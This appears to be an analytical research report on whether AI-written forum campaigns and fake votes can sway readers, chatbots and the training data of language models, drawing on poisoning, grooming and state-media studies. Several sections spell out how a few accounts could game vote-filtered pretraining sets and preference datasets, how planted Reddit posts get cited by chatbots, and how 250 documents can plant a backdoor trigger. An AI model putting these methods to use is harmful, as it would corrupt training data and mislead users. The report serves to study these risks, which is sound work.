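Sceptics have a good deal of evidence that AI-written posts often reach few people. OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far their material spreads. Category 1 describes activity on one platform with no sign that outsiders amplified it. The ratings for four activities suggest that writing comments was the least effective use of a model:

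| Activity | Main use of the models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad Grammar", an earlier network on Telegram | Writing comments | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines, social media comments | Writing comments | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Revising articles and writing to editors | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Writing internal reports, with some forged documents and audio scripts | 5 |

Bad Grammar's comments received very few likes or replies. OpenAI found that they were usually a minority of the replies to any post, so they did not drown out other views. The Iranian articles did better because real publications ran them, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. In the Russian case, the operators said they had sent Peruvian schools a forged email asking for events that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction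 from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Little of that reach depended on software's ability to write many different posts.

Operators' own claims of success deserve little trust. Bot Mutiny reports that the Russian team took credit for events it had nothing to do with. Like the Iranians who counted other people's views, they had a superior to impress. Keller and colleagues described the same principal-agent problem in paid astroturfing, but workers can now use a chatbot to write flattering reports about their results.

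OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. That conclusion seems to fit the evidence, although an AI company has an obvious interest in reaching it. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University quoted by Bot Mutiny, put more weight on the model's contribution, saying it helped the Iranian operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

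These ratings may also understate what campaigns can do. As with takedown lists, careless campaigns may be over-represented, and they may be less persuasive than careful ones. The scale also measures spread, not influence. Readers can change their minds without liking a comment, and many people can see an article without believing it. Hostile replies under a broadcaster's posts might aim to intimidate its staff or make its critics look numerous, and a count of likes would not measure either effect.

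The Zurich results and the sceptical case can both be right. Operators on most social media have to compete for attention before they can persuade anyone. On r/changemyview, people who post are asking for replies and will probably read them, so the researchers hardly had to compete. Even there, the analysed posts produced only about 70 deltas in a forum with millions of users. Deltas don't capture any effect on people who read the comments silently, and nobody has measured it.

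Jaidka and Ahmed argue that modest effects become important when messages are cheap to produce in large numbers. This is true only if people read the additional messages. Their argument is more plausible in small communities, where a few replies can make up much of a discussion. The parking operator's five replies make up a quarter of the parking thread, but they would go unnoticed among thousands of comments on national news.

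The low reach of most known campaigns is good evidence against claims that AI comments already sway whole populations. It is weaker evidence about local forums and specialist communities, which AI companies' investigators have less reason to examine. Likes and views also measure only a comment's effect on people who saw it at the time. A reply that nobody liked can stay in the thread for years, and anyone who copies the forum will copy that reply too.

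## How online discussion becomes training and test data

A forum thread becomes opinion data when someone uses it as evidence of what people think or prefer. Votes and survey answers can be opinion data too. A developer who copies the parking thread could use it to train a language model, to teach a model which answers people like, or to test what a model knows about public opinion. A chatbot could also look up the thread while answering a question about parking, with no training at all. The operator's five accounts could affect each use differently:

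| Route | What the developer or chatbot takes | What the five accounts could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, sometimes selected by votes | The words a model learns from, and which pages pass a vote filter |
| Preference data | Pairs of replies and their scores | Which reply counts as the better one |
| Evaluation | Replies or survey answers that stand for human opinion or skill | The human baseline |
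| Retrieval | The live thread | The answer a chatbot gives today |

AI companies disclose little about their current training data, so the best-documented examples of the first two routes are several years old.

### Text for pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Most text on the web is low quality, so developers need an easy way to find the good pages. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues used Reddit votes (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). They collected links posted to Reddit and kept those with at least three karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. They treated the score as a sign that readers had found a page interesting, educational or just funny. The 45 million links yielded a dataset called WebText, with about 8 million documents.

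WebText contained the pages that Reddit posts linked to but not the discussions about them, so a fake account could alter the training data without writing any of it. A new Reddit post starts with one point from its author, so the parking operator could reach the three-point threshold by posting a link to a company press release from one account and upvoting it from two others. The threshold offered almost no protection against someone with three accounts, though it was a reasonable way to remove millions of pages that nobody liked.

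Those votes also indirectly affected GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that an expanded WebText supplied about 4% of the available text but 22% of the text used in training. They also trained a classifier to pick pages resembling WebText and a few other trusted collections from a general web crawl, so Reddit users' votes helped determine which pages were selected even among those never posted to Reddit.

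Newer datasets may not use votes. FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset from 2024, consists of pages selected by a classifier that was trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. Outsiders don't know whether the leading companies still use votes to select training data.

More is publicly known about who may train on the discussions themselves. Reddit announced a licence with Google in February 2024, on the day it filed to go public, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). The deal is reportedly worth about $60 million a year and lets Google train on Reddit content and show it to users, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's licence also allows training, according to Quartz (2026). Fischer's *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (2026) reports that Reddit had more than 27 billion posts and comments by the third quarter of 2026, and that its non-advertising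 revenue, which includes these licences, was $48 million that quarter. Investors had hoped for more licences, and Reddit's shares had a record fall after it announced no new ones with its second-quarter results, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

Reddit has also made unlicensed copying harder. Willison (2024) noticed that from about late June 2024 Reddit used its robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers may visit, to ask all crawlers to stay away, though Google apparently received a different version. A year later, Reddit said it had caught AI companies copying its posts from the Internet Archive and would block the archive from most of the site, according to a Verge report quoted by Willison (2025). In October 2026 the company announced that it would gradually require most readers to log in. Fischer writes that this is partly to stop scraping,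 since most unauthorised copying is of pages anyone can open without an account.

These measures affect who can copy Reddit and at what price, but they don't remove fake replies. A company that pays for the parking thread gets the same twenty replies as one that scrapes it.

A licence permits a company to train on Reddit but doesn't show whether it did or how much text it used. Claude Fable 5.2's success at identifying who wrote new Reddit comments is indirect evidence that it had learned from those users' older posts, but it doesn't show where Anthropic got them. Reddit has sued Anthropic over scraping, but the posts could also have come from older public copies of the site.

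### Votes as labels for what people prefer

After pretraining, developers teach a model to give answers people like, using records of which of two texts people preferred (preference data). Paying people to compare answers is expensive, but forums already have millions of scored comments.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP, contains about 385,000 comparisons from 18 Reddit forums, including r/changemyview. Its creators could not simply assume that the comment with more votes was better, because early comments have longer to collect them. They therefore used a rule:

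1. Take a post that asks a question or makes a request, and two comments that reply to it directly.
2. Check which comment came later.
3. If the later comment has the higher score, record it as preferred, since it won despite having less time.
4. If the earlier comment has the higher score, discard the pair.

The rule handles timing well, but it is reliable only if each vote comes from a different reader with an honest opinion. If a resident's reply in the parking thread has 10 points and one of the operator's replies, posted an hour later, has 9, SHP's rule discards the pair. If the operator's other four accounts upvote the later reply, it reaches 13 points, and the dataset records it as the preferred reply. The documentation suggests that developers may want to use only pairs with a large gap in score, such as when one comment has twice the score of the other. If all five accounts also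 downvote the resident's reply, the scores become 13 and 5, and the pair passes that test too.

One boosted reply can also win several comparisons. If it was the last of the twenty and had the highest score, it would beat each of the other 19.

An operator can do all of this with votes alone, without using a language model or writing anything. Text detectors can't examine votes, and only the platform can see who cast them. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found Reddit votes advertised for about two cents each, although an advertisement doesn't show how many survive Reddit's checks. If Reddit later removes fake votes, a dataset copied beforehand keeps the old scores.

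Developers have used this kind of data to train models. Meta's paper on Llama 2 (2023) lists about 75,000 SHP comparisons among the 2.9 million (about 2.6%) used to train its reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic first trained their preference models on Reddit and Stack Exchange votes, then on comparisons made by hired people. Neither company has said that its current models use forum votes. Most posts in SHP are from before ChatGPT's release, so it should include few accounts run by language models, but people were already manipulating votes by hand.

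Developers can also keep only the comments that readers rewarded and train a model to imitate them. The Zurich researchers did this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on r/changemyview comments that had earned deltas. Selection of this kind can concentrate campaign text. If agents wrote 1% of a forum's comments and earned deltas 17% of the time, while people earned them 3% of the time, the agents' share of the rewarded comments would be

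(0.01 × 0.17) / (0.01 × 0.17 + 0.99 × 0.03) = 5.4%.

The filter would raise the agents' share more than fivefold because their comments scored well on what it measures. The 17% figure comes from the Zurich experiment's generic condition and is probably higher than a typical campaign could achieve.

### Forum replies as a test of persuasion

OpenAI has used r/changemyview to test how persuasive its models are. According to its system card for o1, a model released in December 2024, the company gave models existing posts from the forum and asked for replies that might change the author's mind. Hired evaluators then rated the persuasiveness of human and AI replies from 1 to 5, without input from the posts' authors. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings and reported that replies from its best models at that point scored above human ones about 80–90% of the time.

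OpenAI's test differs from the Zurich experiment, which posted replies on the live forum. OpenAI's evaluators knew they were taking part in a test, and they rated an argument against someone else's opinion rather than reconsidering their own. The test doesn't require deltas, but people must have written the replies it treats as human.

If the baseline contained AI-written replies, the test would tend to understate the models' advantage. Let *w* be the chance that a model's reply beats a human one, and *q* the share of supposedly human replies that a similar model wrote. A model should beat those about half the time, so the measured result would be

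(1 − *q*)*w* + *q*/2.

With *w* at 85% and *q* at 10%, the measured result is 81.5%, a small error of 3.5 points despite a high rate of contamination. The Zurich comments began in November 2024, so the replies OpenAI used for o1 probably include few or none of them. Contamination is a greater concern for tests built from newer threads.

The test no longer has an official purpose, because in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It may still run the test internally. In early 2025 OpenAI told TechCrunch that the test was unrelated to its Reddit licence, but did not explain how it had obtained the posts.

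### Surveys as a test of whose opinions a model reflects

The best-known tests of whose opinions a model reflects use surveys instead of forums. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center asked its panel of American adults. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it. For a yes/no question, the score is 1 minus the difference between the model's probability for "yes" and the share of people who said yes. If 60% of people support parking charges and a model gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the model scores 0.8. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other countries, using questions from Pew's international surveys and the World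 Values Survey.

These surveys would be much harder for an operator to enter than a forum. Pew invites people from random samples of addresses or telephone numbers, so nobody can join its American panel by opening an account. Interviewers for the World Values Survey mostly meet respondents in person. Even if fake respondents made up 5% of the sample in the parking example and all answered "yes", measured support would rise only from 60% to 62%. The model's score would rise to 0.82, making the model look slightly more representative than it was.

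Many cheaper online surveys are opt-in, meaning people volunteer to take them, often for money. These surveys have had unreliable respondents since before chatbots. In a 2022 Pew experiment, 12% of respondents under 30 in an opt-in survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true figure is close to zero, but some people tick any answer to finish quickly.

Language models make fake survey respondents much harder to recognise. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys consistently with an assigned age, education and set of opinions. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are trick questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the leader in seven national polls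 before the 2024 US presidential election. Those numbers are small because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people where one candidate leads by 765 to 735, 31 extra responses for the other candidate reverse the result.

Westwood's experiment shows that an agent can pass as a person, but it doesn't show that many already do. Most evidence on actual use is about real people who get help from a language model. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on Prolific, a site that pays research participants, and 34% said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. Someone who does this may still be giving their own opinion, like the non-native speaker who polishes a forum post. But the answer may also contain reasons the model supplied, and a researcher reading it can't tell which ones.

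The quality of a survey baseline therefore depends mostly on how people got into the sample. Nobody draws a sample of forum users. Anyone can join, most members never post, and nobody knows how many people saw the parking thread and chose not to reply. Even with the operator's accounts removed, the remaining fifteen replies would be poor evidence of what the city's residents think.

### Chatbots that read the live thread

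A fake reply can reach a chatbot's users long before anyone trains a new model. When someone asks a chatbot with web search whether their town should charge for parking, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The chatbot turns the question into one or more searches.
2. A search engine returns a list of pages, which might include the parking thread.
3. Software adds text from some of those pages to the model's input.
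4. The model writes an answer from that text and usually cites the pages.

The model itself doesn't change, so the effect should end when the search system stops returning the thread. But the reply can stay online for years if nobody removes it. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. Readers traced the advice to a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier.

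Estimates of how often chatbots cite Reddit measure different things. EMARKETER's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies* quotes a figure from Semrush, a marketing software company, that Reddit appears in 11.3% of answers across three AI search tools. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations, and the social media sites among them, including Reddit and YouTube, received 8.8% of that share, or about 2.1% of the total. The two results may be compatible, because answers with citations had nine on average, so 2.1% of citations could be spread over as many as 19% of those answers. People also probably get more Reddit links when they ask about products than when they ask about climate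 policy.

These shares can change overnight. Willison relays figures from Promptwatch, which monitors chatbot answers, showing that Reddit's share in ChatGPT's searches rose from under 0.5% to 16–17% on 8 August 2026, around the time of a ChatGPT update. By 18 August, Promptwatch reported that ChatGPT had become much less likely to use Reddit. The figures cover only the prompts Promptwatch tracks, but they suggest that a planted post can gain or lose most of its audience because of a decision at OpenAI.

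Allaham and Diakopoulos also ran a text detector on the cited pages they could copy. It flagged about 16% as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% of the pages cited by ChatGPT to 27.8% of those cited by Copilot. The detector missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share here and wrongly flagged few human-written pages, the true figure would be about 23%. Only 2.9% of the flagged pages came from the 25 most-cited sites, so most were on obscure websites rather than on sites like Reddit. A machine-written page, like a machine-written forum post, is not necessarily part of a campaign.

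### Posts planted for chatbots to repeat

Marketers call the effort to get a brand into chatbot answers generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Some companies do this openly. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) describes companies such as Sonos and Spotify answering customers on Reddit and correcting mistakes. Readers and chatbots can identify the company as the source of these posts. A company that plants praise that appears to come from an independent customer is astroturfing, and a chatbot may present that praise as the opinion of Reddit users.

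Bloomberg interviewed Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM creates Reddit content to get brands cited by chatbots. Ahmed said that ChatGPT had cited some of ReachLLM's posts within a day, and that Reddit had since removed some of them. ReachLLM keeps publishing so that newer posts are available when Reddit removes the old ones. Her account is good evidence that the practice exists and sometimes works, although she sells the service and so has a reason to emphasise its successes. Bloomberg also mentions a Cornell Tech study which found that user-posted content can manipulate the results of AI research tools.

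Ahmed said some clients in niche industries had benefited from creating and moderating their own forums. This weakens an important defence, because a moderator who works for a brand is unlikely to remove that brand's posts. Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of Reddit's post and comment removals in the second half of 2025.

Moderators' efforts to stop covert advertising can also shut out honest members. 404 Media reports that the moderators of r/biohackers accused peptide and hormone companies of posting there covertly, and eventually banned all new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The ban blocks genuine questions on those subjects along with the advertising. The moderators' account is informed because they saw the pattern every day, but it doesn't prove which companies paid for which posts.

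On 6 July 2026 Reddit said that it examines signals from the moment someone opens an account, and uses language models to look for "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior and artificial hype". It said its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter. According to Social Media Today, Reddit also reduced false positives by more than 40%.

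Press accounts disagree about what the figures mean. Bloomberg reports that users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier, whereas Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* compares the figure with the previous three months. Social Media Today took the numbers as a sign of much more inauthentic activity, but Reddit told Bloomberg that its tools had mainly got better at finding it. Reddit's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it without ground truth, because a detector can catch more posts either when there are more fakes or when it misses fewer. A 40% fall in false positives is also hard to interpret without the original rate. "Spam" covers much more than planted recommendations, so the figures don't show how many of those Reddit finds.

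### Concentrated praise in knife forums

Outsiders can at least count how often each account recommends a product. Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, wanted to know whether a few accounts were steering people who asked what to buy. For *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six Reddit forums about knives.

Software extracted the brand names from each comment. Vijeh then scored the 987 accounts with at least ten comments by how often they named a brand, giving more weight to accounts that kept naming the same one. The top 5%, or 49 accounts, wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where someone wanted buying advice (about 166 of 1,471). To estimate the share expected by chance, Vijeh kept every mention in place and shuffled the authors' names among them 1,000 times. The 49 accounts averaged 7.9% in the shuffled data, or about 50 fewer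 mentions. For one brand, they wrote 31% of the mentions, compared with an expected 8%.

Vijeh argues that this shows concentration but not who paid for it. The method is another reason for caution, because ranking accounts by how often they name brands will tend to pick out people who answer buying questions, whether or not they are paid. A helpful member who spends most of their time in buying threads will name a brand in nearly every comment, because that is what people there are asking for. The single-brand figure is more striking, but if that brand was the most extreme of many, some of the gap could be luck.

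The accounts were 4.5 years old on average and had posted in 66 forums, much like a comparison group. These histories don't rule out paid commenting, because Vijeh found companies advertising comments from old accounts with established histories. Nothing connects those companies to the knife forums. An enthusiast, an employee posting in their spare time and a paid commenter could all leave the same public record.

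A chatbot that summarises the buying threads has even less information than Vijeh did. It may read only a few replies, without the posters' histories or any count of how often the same accounts recommend the same knife. If three of five replies praise one brand, the chatbot could reasonably report that most people in the thread recommend it, even if all three came from one fan or one company.

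## Whether planted opinion changes what a model learns

A chatbot that looks up the parking thread can repeat the operator's view only while its search system keeps returning the thread. Training could make the effect last longer, because a model keeps what it has learned even if the forum later deletes the replies. In their article on AI swarms, Schroeder and colleagues warn that operators could flood the web with invented discussion, which would become part of models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) when developers next retrain them. They call this threat "not theoretical" but don't test it.

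The argument needs five premises:

1. The campaign escapes detection.
2. Its text survives the process that turns web pages into training data.
3. The text carries enough weight to shift what the model learns.
4. Later training and testing don't correct the shift.
5. The model's output then influences people, or becomes text that later models learn from.

A chain like this can fail even when every premise is likely. If each premise had a 70% chance of holding for a given campaign, independently of the others, all five would hold only 17% of the time. With enough campaigns, though, some would still satisfy all five.

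Small, quiet campaigns often do escape detection, since even the best coordination detector in the Telegram experiment ranked few of their channels near the top. The other four premises are harder to judge.

### Poisoning, grooming, contamination and collapse

People use several terms for bad training data, and evidence about one problem often gets cited as evidence about another.

| Term | Meaning | What it would look like in the parking case |
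|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone deliberately places material in training data to change a model's behaviour | The company writes replies designed to make a future model recommend parking charges |
| LLM grooming | Someone publishes large amounts of material so that language models will absorb or retrieve it | The company fills hundreds of websites with praise for parking charges |
| Ordinary contamination | Misleading material ends up in training data although nobody was aiming at a model | The operator wants to convince residents, and a developer happens to copy the thread |
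| Model collapse | Models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose variety and accuracy | Chatbots write most posts about parking, and less common opinions disappear from later models |

Grooming is a form of poisoning only when the material reaches the training data. Most forum campaigns would cause ordinary contamination, because their operators are trying to persuade readers. Their text is probably less effective at changing a model than text designed to do so.

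### Getting into the training data

Developers discard much of what they copy from the web, including duplicates, spam and pages that score badly on quality filters, so a campaign's text may never reach a model. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, suggests that whether it does depends largely on chance. DFRLab searched for known propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It then gave the opening sentence of some articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without chatbot training, to see whether the model would continue them word for word.

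| Material | What Common Crawl held | Whether the model could continue it |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A news site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese PR firms | Empty pages, because the crawler doesn't run the code that loads the text | No |
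| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Yes, in at least one case |
| The English site of Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network | 37 pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later | Untestable, because most of the articles are newer than the model |

A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so the Doppelgänger pages may still have been in the training data. Even when a model can recite a text, that doesn't show which copy it learned from. The Glassbridge press release, for example, also appeared on PR Newswire, a large distribution service, so a model could have learned it there.

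Some developers now specifically filter propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data and knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this. The paper notes that Russian law punishes dissent on some subjects, so Russian web text on them mostly reflects the one permitted view. It also cites a Latvian regulator that restricts access to domains linked to Russian state media.

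Blocking domains keeps planted text out of training data only while the text stays on those domains. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that only 12% of the training documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated news came from a known government or news site. Most of the rest had presumably spread to other sites through copying and quotation. Planted text can also gain credibility when a trusted source cites it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia pages that cite Pravda sites.

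The parking replies are already on a site that developers pay to copy, so they don't need to spread further. Removing duplicates would catch a campaign that pasted the same reply five times, but might miss five differently worded replies. Replies from forum campaigns therefore seem quite likely to survive data preparation.

### How much weight planted comments carry

Suppose that 40% of the organic comments about parking charges support them, and that 5% of all comments are planted ones in favour. A developer who counted every comment equally would measure support as

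0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 1 = 43%.

Now suppose that the developer gives more weight to comments with more votes, and the operator's fake votes give each planted comment four times the weight of an organic one. Measured support becomes

(0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 4) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 4) = 0.58 / 1.15 = 50.4%.

In general, if *s* is true support, *q* the planted share of comments and *w* the weight of a planted comment relative to an organic one,

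measured support = [(1 − *q*)*s* + *wq*] / [(1 − *q*) + *wq*].

| Planted share of comments | Measured support, equal weight | Measured support, planted comments weighted four times |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 1% | 41% | 42% |
| 5% | 43% | 50% |
| 10% | 46% | 58% |
| 25% | 55% | 74% |

At a planted share of 5%, a weight of 3.8 is enough to turn a minority view into an even split, so fake votes may matter more than the planted text.

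The example is a rough simplification because it treats a model as a tally of the comments it has read. A model might learn that one forum favours charges without concluding that the whole city does. Other sources also dilute the effect. If this forum supplied a tenth of the training text about parking charges, and the rest reflected true support, the 50.4% would fall to 41%.

Dilution is the most serious objection to the argument, because training sets are enormous. The 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl equal only 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion pages in one monthly release. But a model's answer about parking depends mainly on the training text about parking, so the planted share of that text matters more than the planted share of the whole training set. DFRLab goes too far in predicting that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew answers on subjects important to Russian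 foreign policy, since it didn't measure their share of the text on those subjects.

Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Of the 189 million documents in that part, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name.

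### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger training sets protect a model from poisoning. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more training text, as is standard. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document consisted of a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

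The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data in a second experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in tests that poisoned the fine-tuning data.

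The study's result for a trigger phrase does not show that 250 forum comments could change a model's opinions. DFRLab comes close to drawing that conclusion when it cites the study as showing that 250 documents can compromise the answers of highly capable models. The trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so every document containing it trains the model toward the same response. Adding a billion clean documents doesn't change that. Planted text about parking charges is different because organic text on the same subject dilutes it. If 250 planted documents are 5% of 5,000 documents about parking, they become 0.5% when the developer collects 50,000.

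Souly and colleagues write that they studied a narrow set of behaviours and don't know whether more complex ones need more data. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes the result as applying to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. An earlier experiment they cite is closer to planting opinion. It used about 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. However, those examples were added during fine-tuning, where the model sees far less text than in pretraining and each example has more influence.

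The trigger result probably carries over best to subjects that hardly anyone writes about. If the operator's five replies are the only text about parking on one particular street, no other text competes with them, as was the case with the trigger phrase. Even then, five is far fewer than 250, or even the 100 that failed. A model trained on so little text about the street might also answer "I don't know", or base its answer on text about parking elsewhere.

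### State media and a model's opinions

The best evidence that biased text can shift a model's political answers comes from the third of Waight and colleagues' six studies. They took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model trained on relatively little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They did this separately with three kinds of text: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. Each version then received standard post-training in English, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

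After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The comparison with other state-controlled news suggests that the scripted wording had an effect beyond the choice of topics. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

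The 80% figure measures how often the answers shifted, but not how far, so many small changes in the same direction could produce it. The researchers give an example of a large change. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

This is a much larger dose than a forum campaign could usually deliver. The extra documents came in one block at the end of pretraining, in a language with little earlier training text to outweigh them. In a commercial model's training data, campaign text would be scattered among everything else. China's government also removes critical writing from the web, whereas the parking operator can't delete the fifteen residents' replies. The study makes it plausible that slanted text shifts a model's opinions, but the amount needed in a realistic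 mixture remains unknown.

### What the Pravda audits measured

The usual example of LLM grooming is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the sites published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of the English sites had only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, takes the low readership as a sign that the network is meant for machines. The operators may also have published so much to impress their funders. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

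Three audits in 2025 asked chatbots about subjects that Russian propaganda covers, and they seem to disagree about how well the network is doing.

| Audit | Design | Repeated a false claim | Linked to Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March | 10 chatbots, 15 false claims, 450 responses | 34% | 12% of responses |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts, 416 responses | 5% | 8% of responses |
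| Maristany de las Casas, October | 4 chatbots, 5 topics, 5 languages, 300 responses | not measured | 2 links in total |

The first two audits nearly agree on how often chatbots linked to Pravda. They differ much more on how often chatbots repeated false claims, and their methods explain at least part of that gap. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways, one of them meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. It also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues criticise these choices and note that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of prompts. Their own audit is small, though, with 416 responses from only 13 prompts, which they repeated in two cities and four times with each chatbot.

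*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that 18% of chatbot responses cited sources tied to the Russian state, such as RT. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. The chatbots cited a good deal of Russian state material, but hardly any of it came through the network supposedly built to reach them. Maristany de las Casas concludes that outsiders have too little data to tell whether large-scale grooming is happening.

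Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, subjects on which good sources have published little or nothing. If someone asks about an invented event that only Pravda has reported, a search engine has little else to return. Of the 34 responses that linked to the network, 14 answered NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 answered prompts the researchers had based on details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no links to the network.

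Alyukov and colleagues present the data-void explanation as an alternative to grooming, but the two are compatible. Lawfare describes how an operator can exploit a void by spreading a distinctive story across many fringe sites, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids on purpose. If grooming worked only where it had no competition, we would also expect links to Pravda to appear only on obscure subjects. The data-void explanation does suggest that few people will come across Pravda's claims in ordinary use, but that is less reassuring for a subject like parking in one city, where five replies might be most of what anyone has written.

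None of these audits shows that Pravda changed what a model had learned. A link to an article is evidence that the chatbot retrieved it. In an audit published on 6 March 2025, NewsGuard gives an example of a chatbot citing a Pravda article from 20 February, which leaves almost no time to train a model on it. Schroeder and colleagues use Pravda as their evidence that grooming is already under way. Pravda is good evidence that someone is publishing at a volume that makes little sense for human readers, but not that false stories have reached any model's weights.

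### Whether later training and testing would correct the shift

A model that absorbs a slanted view in pretraining still goes through post-training, where developers can teach it to present several sides of a political question or to avoid taking a side. A shift from 40% to 43% might then not show in its answers, because the chatbot would say "many residents oppose the charge" in either case.

Some shifts seem to survive post-training. Waight and colleagues' Llama model kept its slant, but its post-training was in English and the slant was strongest in Chinese. They also tested commercial models, which had been through much more extensive post-training. Nine research assistants compared translated versions of GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which language each prompt had been in. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable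 to the government 75% of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions. The gap was bigger in larger, more capable models from the same companies.

The researchers found a similar pattern across 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. The researchers have since repeated several of the studies on newer models, with broadly similar results.

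These comparisons don't isolate training data as the cause. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's location affects its choice of data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can't easily separate these factors. A developer might also tune a chatbot to suit users in each language. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations but argue that state media best explains all six together. That seems reasonable for Chinese politics, where they have evidence from training data, a training experiment and commercial models, but the 37-country pattern is only a correlation.

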